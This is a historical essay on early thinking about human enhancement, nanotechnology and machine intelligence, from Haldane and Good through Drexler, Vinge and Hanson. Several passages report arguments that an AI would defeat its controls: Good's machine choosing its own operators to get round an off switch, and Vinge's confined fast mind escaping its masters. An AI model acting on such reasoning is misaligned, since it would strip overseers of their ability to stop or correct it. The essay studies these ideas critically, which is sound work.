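# Human enhancement, nanotechnology and machine intelligence as early long-term concerns

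## The three technologies and the first writing about them, 1923–1985

From the 1980s to the 2000s, a small network of writers treated human enhancement, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as one problem. They thought that each technology could transform human life or end it, and that the arrival of one might bring on the others. The best known were the engineer Eric Drexler, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. In 2026, AI dominates such lists. Looking first at the terms and the older texts these writers inherited makes it easier to see why the earlier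 order looked reasonable and why it changed.

### The terms

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities such as intelligence, health, lifespan or mood above the normal range. A pill that improves memory counts as enhancement when a healthy student takes it, but as treatment when a patient with dementia does.

Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place atoms or molecules precisely. The term is much narrower than "nanotechnology", which now covers most science at the nanometre scale. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) described the goal as a near-universal construction technology. A typical example is turning coal into diamond, since both consist of carbon and differ in how the atoms are arranged. An assembler, a hypothetical molecular device, would build many kinds of structure with atomic precision,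 possibly including copies of itself.

Machine intelligence is intelligence in computers, whether it is programmed, learned or copied from a brain. The chess and checkers programs of the 1950s were early and very narrow examples. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, whatever it is made of. A program that beats every chess grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it is good at only one thing. A machine or an enhanced human that surpassed the best physicists, novelists and treaty negotiators at their own work would qualify. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis, Chalmers (2010) suggested a rough threshold for superintelligence, which is that it be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

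Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Bostrom (2005) described one method, in which technicians would feed thin slices of brain tissue into powerful microscopes, reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a supercomputer. Even people who favour the idea disagree about whether the original person would survive the transfer.

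Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Transhumanists usually regard ageing as a problem for medicine to solve, while most people regard it as a normal part of life.

### Remaking the body

Scientists were writing about redesigning human beings well before these terms existed. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, and soon published a slightly longer version as *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924). He argued that the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics and chemistry to biology. Flying and radio had been scientific problems a generation earlier, he wrote, and were now commercial ones. He expected genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer.

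Haldane's most famous forecast was ectogenesis, his word for growing a fetus outside the womb. He presented it as an essay by an undergraduate 150 years in the future. In Next Nature's (2017) retelling, the student dates the first ectogenetic child to 1951 and regards the practice as universal by 2073. In the passage on the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis* page, fewer than 30 per cent of children in the student's country are still carried in the womb, and the student thinks the effect on social life is far from wholly satisfactory. Haldane expected the idea to offend, observing that people greet a new physical invention as blasphemy and a new biological one as perversion.

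Haldane's main subject in *Daedalus* was biology, but he also discussed machines. He opened with the shellfire of the First World War and asked whether the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had been right to imagine humans becoming parasites on machinery that would eventually displace them. He raised this question as part of the general case against science. Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924) that unless people became kinder, technological power would mainly help them harm one another.

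In 1929 J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, went much further in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, a book about three "enemies of the rational soul". *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015) explains that the World was the Earth's limited resources and unpredictable environment, which Bernal proposed to escape by leaving the planet. The Flesh was the body, and the Devil was the mind's own desires and confusions, which he hoped psychology would master. Bernal reasoned that people had been deliberately altering their surroundings for centuries but had understood their own bodies for only about fifty years, so most of the change in humans lay ahead. He thought natural evolution was too slow to bring it about, so humans would have to interfere in their own making.

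Bernal's end point was a brain living inside a machine and connected to other brains. He thought this would go naturally with space travel, because someone without most of a body would need far less oxygen and find life off the Earth much easier. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper article of December 1929 held by Papers Past, told readers that science would cut man adrift from the Earth, take away his body and most of his appetites, and eventually abolish his separate individuality. It called the essay briskly dogmatic, which seems fair. Bernal thought ordinary humans were an evolutionary dead end that mechanised ones would overtake. Yet he conceded that a person with hands can operate flexible machinery too, which leaves it unclear what advantage a brain in a box would have.

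The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, gave this outlook its name. In his essay "Transhumanism", published in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), he proposed the word for the belief that humanity as a whole, and not just a few individuals, can transcend itself while remaining human. (Some sources date this to 1927, as Bostrom did in the first printing of his history before changing it to 1957 in a reprint.) Huxley was also a eugenicist, and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, while he was promoting transhumanism.

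He did so after eugenics had lost most of its respectability. American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the German programme led to the murder of millions. According to Bostrom, many optimists came to distrust collective plans for improving society and placed their hopes in space travel, medicine and computers instead.

### Feynman's atoms and Good's machine

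Molecular nanotechnology has a thinner prehistory, most of it a single after-dinner talk. The physicist Richard Feynman gave "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" in December 1959, arguing that the laws of physics do not rule out arranging matter atom by atom. He sketched a route in which remote-controlled mechanical hands would build a set a quarter their size, which would build a set a sixteenth of the original size, and so on. Feynman had in mind dense information storage, tiny computers and miniature surgical machines. He did not describe an assembler or warn of catastrophe, and the first book devoted to this kind of manufacturing appeared in 1986.

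Machine intelligence had a longer and better developed literature. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, begins with Butler in 1863 and includes a 1949 passage by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann supposed that there is a critical level of complexity below which automata can build only simpler automata, and above which each can build others more complex than itself, in a process that can become explosive. A similar idea had already appeared in fiction. In *Automata*, a 1929 story that *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* discusses, machines design their own offspring and replace the human race. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. In a passage quoted by Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he added that even if people kept such machines subservient by turning off the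 power at strategic moments, humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned these suggestions into an argument. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to start designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over every problem in science and technology. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled matters, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (roughly 13 to 30 years).

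In the lecture, Good also said he suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having many. He valued work on intelligent programs for ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

The version everyone cites came six years later, in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows, with the fourth step in the fuller form that Chalmers gave it:

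1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it does every kind of intellectual work far better than the cleverest human.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any human.
4. If humans designed the first such machine, it can design something more intelligent than they could, and therefore more intelligent than itself.
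5. The second machine is a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it, then to the third, and onwards. Intelligence rises rapidly and leaves humans far behind. This is the "intelligence explosion".
6. Humans need invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo printed the condition, but Chalmers and Bostrom both end their quotations just before it. The omission is unfortunate because Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and without the condition he seems uncritically enthusiastic.

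The argument's first three steps are close to true by definition, so its success depends mainly on the fourth and fifth. Both assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. When Chalmers lectured on the argument in 2009, a post on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he would not say what his successive levels of machine intelligence meant. Chalmers defined them in the published paper by comparison with an average human, the most intelligent human and the mouse, but he acknowledged that someone might deny that any single measurable property deserves to be called intelligence.

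Good's argument also leaves open how large the gains would be. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the first redesign adds 10 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Every machine improves on its predecessor, as the argument requires, but none ever reaches 120. An explosion requires a further premise, that returns to redesign do not shrink too fast, and the six steps do not establish it. Chalmers added the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, and he listed disasters, lack of inclination and deliberate prevention as things that might. He also allowed centuries for the whole process, whereas Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

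The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a companion argument in 1985, about speed. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles with every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

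after which speed would be infinite. Physics forbids that, of course, and the doubling would break down somewhere before the limit. As Chalmers pointed out, this speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion are logically independent. Either could happen alone, though they reinforce each other.

Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good was calling for an association to consider ultraintelligent machines, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Good had also come to doubt that an off switch would be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Few colleagues took this up. Chalmers later judged that the 1965 article went largely unappreciated at the time, despite Good's eminence.

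### What the three had in common

Before the 1980s, there was little joint literature on the three technologies. Haldane and Bernal wrote mainly about bodies, Feynman about matter and Good about computers. Their subjects sometimes overlapped. Bernal imagined putting brains into machines, and Good studied the brain for clues to design because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962) launched cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. By the 1970s, enthusiasts had separate groups for cryonics, life extension and space colonisation, which Bostrom describes as often isolated from one another and without a unified worldview.

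Later writers grouped the three technologies because each seemed able to speed up its own development. Cleverer people would do better research, including research on how to make people cleverer. Machines that build precisely could be used to make better machines of the same kind, and Good had already made a similar argument about computers.

Each technology also seemed able to speed up the others. Bostrom's history describes how molecular nanotechnology could turn sand into supercomputers, and how tiny robots could take a brain apart to scan it for uploading. It also describes nanotechnology abolishing most disease and ageing, which would be a major human enhancement. If Good's machines took over all of science, that would include chemistry and medicine. And enhanced humans might work out how to program a mind.

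No one had observed any of these links, and some were weaker than others. Genetic enhancement has by far the slowest feedback loop, because a child with improved genes needs about 20 years before joining a laboratory, whereas Good's machine could start designing its successor at once.

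## Drexler's nanotechnology and its link to artificial intelligence, 1986–1992

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) combined the three technologies in a single argument. Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, wrote the book for general readers, and most of it concerned manufacturing with molecules. But he also argued that molecular machines would repair human cells and make computers fast enough for powerful AI, and that AI would then design better molecular machines. In one paragraph of the foreword, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, derived better spacecraft, the reversal of ageing, faster and stronger bodies, and intelligent machines made of trillions of tiny processors, all from the ability to stack atoms.

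### From ribosomes to assemblers

Drexler distinguished bulk technology, which moves huge numbers of atoms at once, from molecular technology, which would handle atoms and molecules individually. Bulk technology ranges from flint axes to silicon chips, and even a 1980s transistor contained trillions of atoms.

Chemists already made complicated molecules, but mostly by mixing substances in a liquid and letting their molecules collide. Suppose a chemist wants to replace one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a large molecule. Small molecules drifting in a solution would seldom react only at that spot. Drexler proposed a machine that would hold the large molecule and press a small reactive one against it at the chosen place until the two bonded, a method now usually called positional assembly. Repeating this step many times would build a solid object with its atoms where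 the designer wanted them. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the machine could also supply energy by pushing the molecules together, forcing reactions that would not happen easily by themselves. An assembler would be a programmable machine of this kind with a wide range of reactive molecules as its tools.

Drexler's main evidence was the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. So a programmable molecular machine that builds parts for other molecular machines already exists. Biologists had separated ribosomes into more than fifty pieces and got working ribosomes back by mixing the pieces in a test tube.

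Drexler also used cells to answer several objections from physics. One objection was that heat would shake molecular machines too much for them to work, but the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, with help from enzymes that proofread the copy. Cells also survive radiation damage by repairing and replacing parts.

Still, the ribosome is evidence for a narrower claim than Drexler needed. It joins amino acids end to end in water and leaves the chain to fold by itself. An assembler would add many kinds of molecule at any point on a rigid object made of diamond, ceramic or metal. Drexler admitted that no cell makes diamond fibre. He argued that evolution proceeds by small changes and cannot shut a cell down to replace its protein machinery, so the absence of assemblers in nature is only weak evidence against them. That is a good reply to the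 objection, but it is not evidence that a diamond-building machine would work.

Drexler expected engineers to develop assemblers in stages. They would first learn to design proteins that fold predictably, which he thought easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, because designers can choose the easy cases. Protein machines would then build tougher machines, some of which would be assemblers. He expected the whole development to take ten to fifty years, putting its completion between 1996 and 2036. Each stage would be profitable, so he thought assemblers were almost inevitable.

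How much an assembler could build was later disputed, particularly between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. Drexler wrote in his main text that assemblers would make almost anything the laws of nature allow, but conceded in a note that some possible things would be beyond them. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, reports him saying that he used "universal assembler" in a section heading without arguing for universality in the strong sense, and that he considers building "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularisation of his idea. Both points are fair, but some readers understandably took away the stronger claim, because the heading was in large type and the chapter opens with another scientist's hope of structuring matter "atom by atom".

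### Thirty-six doublings

If an assembler can build almost anything, it can presumably build another assembler. Drexler estimated how long this would take in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. He put the parts of a replicator, including a simple computer of about 100 million atoms, at less than 150 million atoms altogether. He then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin for error. If the machine places a million atoms per second, copying takes

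1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds,

or nearly 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. A single machine working alone would make 36 copies. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles every round and reaches

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736,

or about 69 billion.

All 69 billion replicators together would weigh only a little over a milligram, assuming that their atoms weigh as much as carbon atoms on average and each replicator therefore has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. If they kept multiplying at the same rate, they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38. Drexler made this extrapolation himself, and added that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then.

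The bottle matters because it holds ready-made molecules of the right kind. Outside it, a replicator would have to find raw materials, break them down, get energy from somewhere and get rid of heat. Freitas and Merkle also point out that calculations of this sort treat replicators as immortal, when real ones would probably wear out. If each machine broke after making two copies, growth would still be exponential but much slower, and ten hours would produce about 63 million machines, roughly a thousandth of Drexler's number.

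In the "grey goo" scenario that Drexler warned of in 1986, tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) covers factors that might slow these machines, including how fast they could disperse, how much energy they would need, whether they could find enough of the right chemical elements, and how well living things would resist. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the environment.

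Heat was especially important because faster swarms of replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect, which Freitas thought would give people time to respond. He assumed that replicators would use about 100 megajoules to process each kilogram of material. At that rate, a tonne of replicators that built a second tonne in 1,000 seconds would need an average of 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station, and would release most of it as heat. A swarm could avoid this by working slowly, but Freitas calculated that one slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to finish.

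Freitas's paper got a mixed reception on the Extropians mailing list, an early internet forum for people interested in these technologies. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate, but thought he had made the contest too easy for the defenders. Finney complained that Freitas gave the defenders a system that checks every cell on the planet, and the attackers machines less efficient than green plants. He argued that by the time anyone could build such a defence, cruder goo might have destroyed the world several times over. Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with these points in a reply. McCluskey (2000), writing on another list, doubted that the heat produced by the goo would necessarily slow it down.

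Freitas had considered replicators that would take carbon from carbon dioxide and hydrogen from water vapour in the air. Finney, however, questioned whether anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, noting that most large nanotechnology designs also needed metals or other heavier elements.

Freitas's analysis therefore makes destruction within days much less plausible, at least for machines with the energy needs he assumed. It does not rule out grey goo, and 20 months of warning would help only if people had a defence to deploy.

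### Automated engineers and repaired cells

Drexler first linked nanotechnology to AI through computers. Engineers with assemblers could build three-dimensional circuits with atomic precision. He did not know how fast electronic circuits this small would be, because the quantum behaviour of their electrons was hard to calculate. He therefore also considered a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to go, so the delay would be about a tenth of that in the computers of 1986. Such a machine, with a billion bytes of storage, would fit into a box the size of a bacterium. He expected electronic versions to be even faster.

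AI also influenced Drexler's thinking about nanotechnology. In the chapter "Thinking Machines", he discussed EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game. He took it as an early sign that software could do design work. He saw no reason why an automated engineer should have to resemble a person, though a program that passes for a person might. He thought it might even be a market of simple programs, some proposing designs and others selling criticism of them.

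Together, these claims describe a loop in which better design software speeds the development of assemblers, assemblers build much faster computers, and those computers run better design software. Good's intelligence explosion had depended on machines improving their own designs. In Drexler's version, the machines would also get new hardware, built with a manufacturing technology they had helped invent.

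Drexler imagined automated engineers working a million times faster than human ones, so that a year of their work would equal a million years of ordinary engineering. This estimate seems too high, because an engineer who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for experiments. Drexler could reply that molecular machines move very quickly and that good simulations replace many tests, but the quality of those simulations also depends on experiments, especially in biology.

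Medicine connected Drexler's nanotechnology to human enhancement. Drexler (1985), in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe, described a technology that would let people live indefinitely in perfect health. He told the audience that he had started from an engineer's question about what future technology could do, not from a wish for such a life. If disease and ageing consist of molecules in the wrong arrangement, then machines that rearrange molecules should be able to correct them. *Cryonics* magazine printed the talk. It offered an account of how later doctors might repair the damage done by freezing, which people who had arranged to be frozen needed.

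The same machines could also enhance the body, so Minsky's foreword could move directly from healing disease to making bodies faster and stronger. The evidence for these uses was weaker than for manufacturing. A ribosome follows instructions, but nobody in 1986 could have written the instructions a cell repair machine would need to detect what had gone wrong in a damaged cell and determine what a healthy one should look like.

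### Shields, sealed laboratories and the case against a ban

Drexler thought accidents were the easier half of the safety problem. Designers could fit replicators with a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. He also doubted that replicators would evolve. Most computer programs fail when someone changes them at random, and replicators run by computers would probably fail too.

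Theft and deliberate misuse worried Drexler more, because the opponent would be intelligent. He thought a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a period when someone could build the weapon before anyone could build the defence, and most of his proposals were ways of getting through that period.

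Drexler began by assuming that some government or group of governments would develop assemblers first. He called it the "leading force" and asked readers to pretend that it was wise and well-meaning. It would give the public limited assemblers, which could make houses, cars or toothbrushes but not weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. People who already had cheap goods would have less reason to steal unrestricted assemblers or develop their own.

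Drexler proposed sealed assembler laboratories for researchers, who would still need to experiment freely. Each would be about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair inside shells of diamond and a layer of explosive metal and oxidiser. If anyone tried to break in, the charge would destroy the contents. A user could send instructions in and get information out, but no material could leave. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from a later popular book, compares a centimetre of wall around a micron-wide device to several kilometres of wall around a person.

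These measures would only give engineers time to develop what Drexler called active shields, automated defences made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators roughly as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers would stage contests between attackers and defenders inside sealed laboratories. They would also design ahead, working out the plans on computers before the tools to build them existed. Drexler was optimistic because cells, bodies and societies have all long kept up defences against invaders. He admitted that these defences often fail. An immune system that protects most of a population most of the time would be a poor model for a shield that must never let a single replicator through.

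AI was essential to this plan, because only very fast automated engineers could shorten the dangerous period enough. Drexler thought people could trust these engineers, "at least by human standards". He proposed systems with many different parts that check one another, some of them rejecting plans on ethical grounds, as a conscience does. This works well if the parts fail independently. Three checkers that each miss one bad plan in ten will then together miss only one in a thousand, but if all three share the same flaw, they may miss the same one in ten. Drexler asked for diverse designs for this reason, but he did not show that diversity would be enough for systems much more capable than their makers. This was the weakest step in his safety argument, and he spent much less time on it than on the walls of the laboratories.

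Drexler's account of the politics also offered little reassurance to anyone who did not trust the leading force. He suggested that this force might destroy the records of how it had built the first assemblers. He also thought it would probably gain an overwhelming military advantage for a while and, if the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, would use its strength to stop opponents from catching up.

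Drexler nevertheless thought a ban would be worse. Companies and armies had strong reasons to pursue each step towards assemblers, so a country that stopped would leave the lead to others. Only detailed policing of the whole world could prevent development indefinitely. He considered such policing about as dangerous as the technology itself, and doubted anyone would keep it up forever. Waiting would also cost many lives that nanotechnology could have saved. Freitas and Merkle later restated the strategic argument, saying that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise have built defences. The argument depends heavily on the claim that a ban would fail. If governments could enforce a delay even for a few decades, they might use the time to prepare, as Drexler wanted.

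### *Nanosystems* and the Foresight Institute

Many scientists ignored *Engines of Creation* or dismissed it as science fiction. Drexler responded with a fuller technical account in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. On his web page for the earlier book, he referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the physics-based analysis.

In both books Drexler used what he called exploratory engineering, which aims to show that known physical laws permit a machine no one yet has the tools to build. Because the machine can't be tested, the designer chooses parts that are easy to analyse, even if better ones may exist, and allows large margins for error. Drexler allowed such a margin when he rounded 150 million atoms up to a billion, and he chose a mechanical computer because it was easy to analyse. This method can establish a minimum for what is possible, but not when the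 machine will be built or whether anyone will find it worth building.

*Nanosystems* applied the method to a narrower range of products and raw materials, mostly stiff structures similar to diamond. Drexler calculated how far heat would push a molecular tool away from its target, how often reactions would go wrong and how much energy moving parts would waste. He concluded that machines could position reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and perform more than a million operations per second. A manufacturing system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and duplicate its own productive capacity in about the same time. His proposal therefore still included replication, though it could take up to ten times as long as the 1,000 seconds in the earlier example.

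Drexler also now emphasised factories instead of free-floating replicators. In such a factory, tiny machines make small blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on up to finished goods. Freitas and Merkle quote his illustration of this "convergent assembly", in which only ten levels separate a car from its molecules if every part consists of a thousand smaller parts. Ten levels are enough because 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰, and a one-tonne car contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms. Such a factory does not need machines that can survive in the wild, which makes accidental grey goo much less likely.

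In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson ranks *Nanosystems* as Drexler's best book and judges that "little in there is likely to be very wrong". That may be right about the calculations, but Drexler had not built any of the machines, and no laboratory had carried out the long sequences of controlled reactions they required. He also said much less about how chemists would make the first one with the tools of 1992. *Nanosystems* made a serious case that such machines could exist, but it did not show that people could build them.

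In 1986, before he had made the technical case for nanotechnology, Drexler founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson. The institute, a non-profit organisation in California, aimed to inform people about the technology and prepare for its consequences. This purpose followed from the argument in *Engines of Creation* that a ban would fail and that defences would take longer to design than weapons, which made an early start the best resource available. The institute held its first nanotechnology conference in 1989. According to Freitas and Merkle, the safeguards first discussed in the book developed through the institute's debates in the 1990s into a set of formal guidelines.

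*Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) called Drexler's following a "cult", traced it to a student group called the Nanotechnology Study Group, and compared *Engines of Creation* to a manifesto. Drexler was still the institute's chairman when he wrote *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) for *Scientific American*, according to its byline.

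## The Extropians, Vinge and Bostrom's first papers, 1988–1998

The Foresight Institute concentrated on nanotechnology. People who were just as interested in intelligent machines, smart drugs and living for centuries found one another through *Extropy*, a magazine that two friends, Max More and Tom Morrow, started in California in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* puts the first print run at 50 copies.

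More was a British philosophy student who had changed his name from Max O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving himself. According to a profile in The Observer (1995), he had been the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. In the Ottawa Citizen's version (1995), he remembered 1970s Britain as a place where everyone expected the world to end and no one was thinking about the future.

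More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. Nobody could measure all of these on one scale, and the word served mainly as a slogan.

The magazine brought the three technologies together almost from the start. According to the contents list on Reboil's wiki page *Extropy*, the second issue had a column of nanotechnology news and a review of *Mind Children*, a book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined machines succeeding humanity. Max More wrote both under his old name. Moravec later contributed to the magazine, as did Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology and cryonics.

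An email list followed in 1991, and a series of conferences began in 1994. Marvin Minsky, who had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, gave the keynote at the second conference, in 1995. According to *The Subculture*, the group grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred by about 1990, with its own handshake and a fashion for adopting new surnames. Though the group was small, its mailing list had unusually able members, and some of their discussions were years ahead of anything in academic journals.

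The Extropians were optimists and, in the early years, mostly libertarians. More's principles included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the idea that good social arrangements grow out of free choices without a central plan. *The Extropian Creed* records the complaint that governments were slowing research in crucial areas. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) advertised a magazine that covered life extension, smart drugs, nanotechnology, machine intelligence, electronic money, encryption and how to abolish income tax. His long list of topics did not include accidents or weapons. Drexler had worried enough about both to design sealed laboratories, so the Extropians' optimism was a choice rather than a consequence of the technology.

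### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge was less cheerful. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent; a large computer network, together with its users, might do so; a person might become so closely connected to a computer that the combination counted as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

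Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it looks, because having several routes makes success much more likely only if they can fail independently. By his own account, the first three depend on better computer hardware and the fourth depends on it indirectly, so a stall in hardware progress would hinder all four.

He called the event the Singularity, meaning a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test changes in the real world. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that could run such simulations at far higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans had left other animals. Science-fiction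 writers had noticed early that the future was becoming harder to imagine. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable within decades.

Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from I. J. Good, but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was possible, and was not sure it was the most frightening outcome. He could also imagine roughly human-level minds surviving as components of larger systems, with some of these minds doing nothing but processing signals.

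Vinge took the case against a Singularity seriously. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In notes he added for a later reprint, Vinge called software the stronger objection. He suggested, half seriously, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold increase in computing power took a program from level 1 to level 2, reaching level 3 would then take another thousandfold increase. Programs could therefore improve slowly even if hardware improved exponentially for decades.

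Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, no one could stop it, for the same competitive reasons Drexler had given against banning assemblers. But he disagreed with Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge thought building strict rules into the machine would not help either, because effective rules would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

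This thought experiment concerns what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence had considered only weak superhumanity.

Vinge used the term intelligence amplification for the routes that start from people and their tools. He guessed that a scientist with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, programs that let human intuition guide a mathematical search, and networks that make a group of people more effective than its members. More speculatively, he discussed connections to the nervous system. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would be valuable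 to a stroke victim otherwise limited to communicating through menus. A much richer link might have to be in place while the brain was still developing, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge expected intelligence amplification to be easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He also hoped it would be safer, since people would take part in the transition and might become their own successors, with some memory of where they came from. He concluded more hesitantly that the proposals might give humanity more options, but that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, he argued, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. That is a fair point, but a designed mind would be kinder only if its designers knew how to make it so.

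### Hanson's copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson had spent nine years in AI research by the time he published *If Uploads Come First* in *Extropy* (Hanson, 1994). He considered what would happen if uploads came before both AI and brain enhancement. Designing intelligence might be so hard, he argued, that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could program a mind, and people might upload a human mind instead. Programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who understood brain cells and their connections could upload a person without understanding how that person thinks.

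The economic consequences arise because uploads can be copied in working order. A copied lawyer can practise law at once, without the many years of care and training a child needs. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. An uploaded lawyer judges that a copy of herself would find life worth living on $20,000, and the copy's hardware, energy and loan repayments would come to another $10,000. Someone lends the money to make the copy, and it starts work. Copying remains worthwhile until competition has pushed the wage down to about $30,000. A few such lawyers are enough to cause this, provided they don't conspire to keep wages up. Most human lawyers lose their jobs, and many of the remaining contract lawyers are copies of the same woman.

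Wages would fall while total wealth rose, because far more work would get done. Hanson concluded that almost everyone could gain. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads would earn more from them than they lost in wages, and could stop working. The argument is sound for anyone with enough capital. Hanson knew that people whose only asset was their ability to work would lose it, and he proposed taxing uploads to compensate them, which he preferred to forbidding the technology. He admitted that political systems often fail to reach such bargains, and noted that if each copy counted as a person, the tax would in effect transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich.

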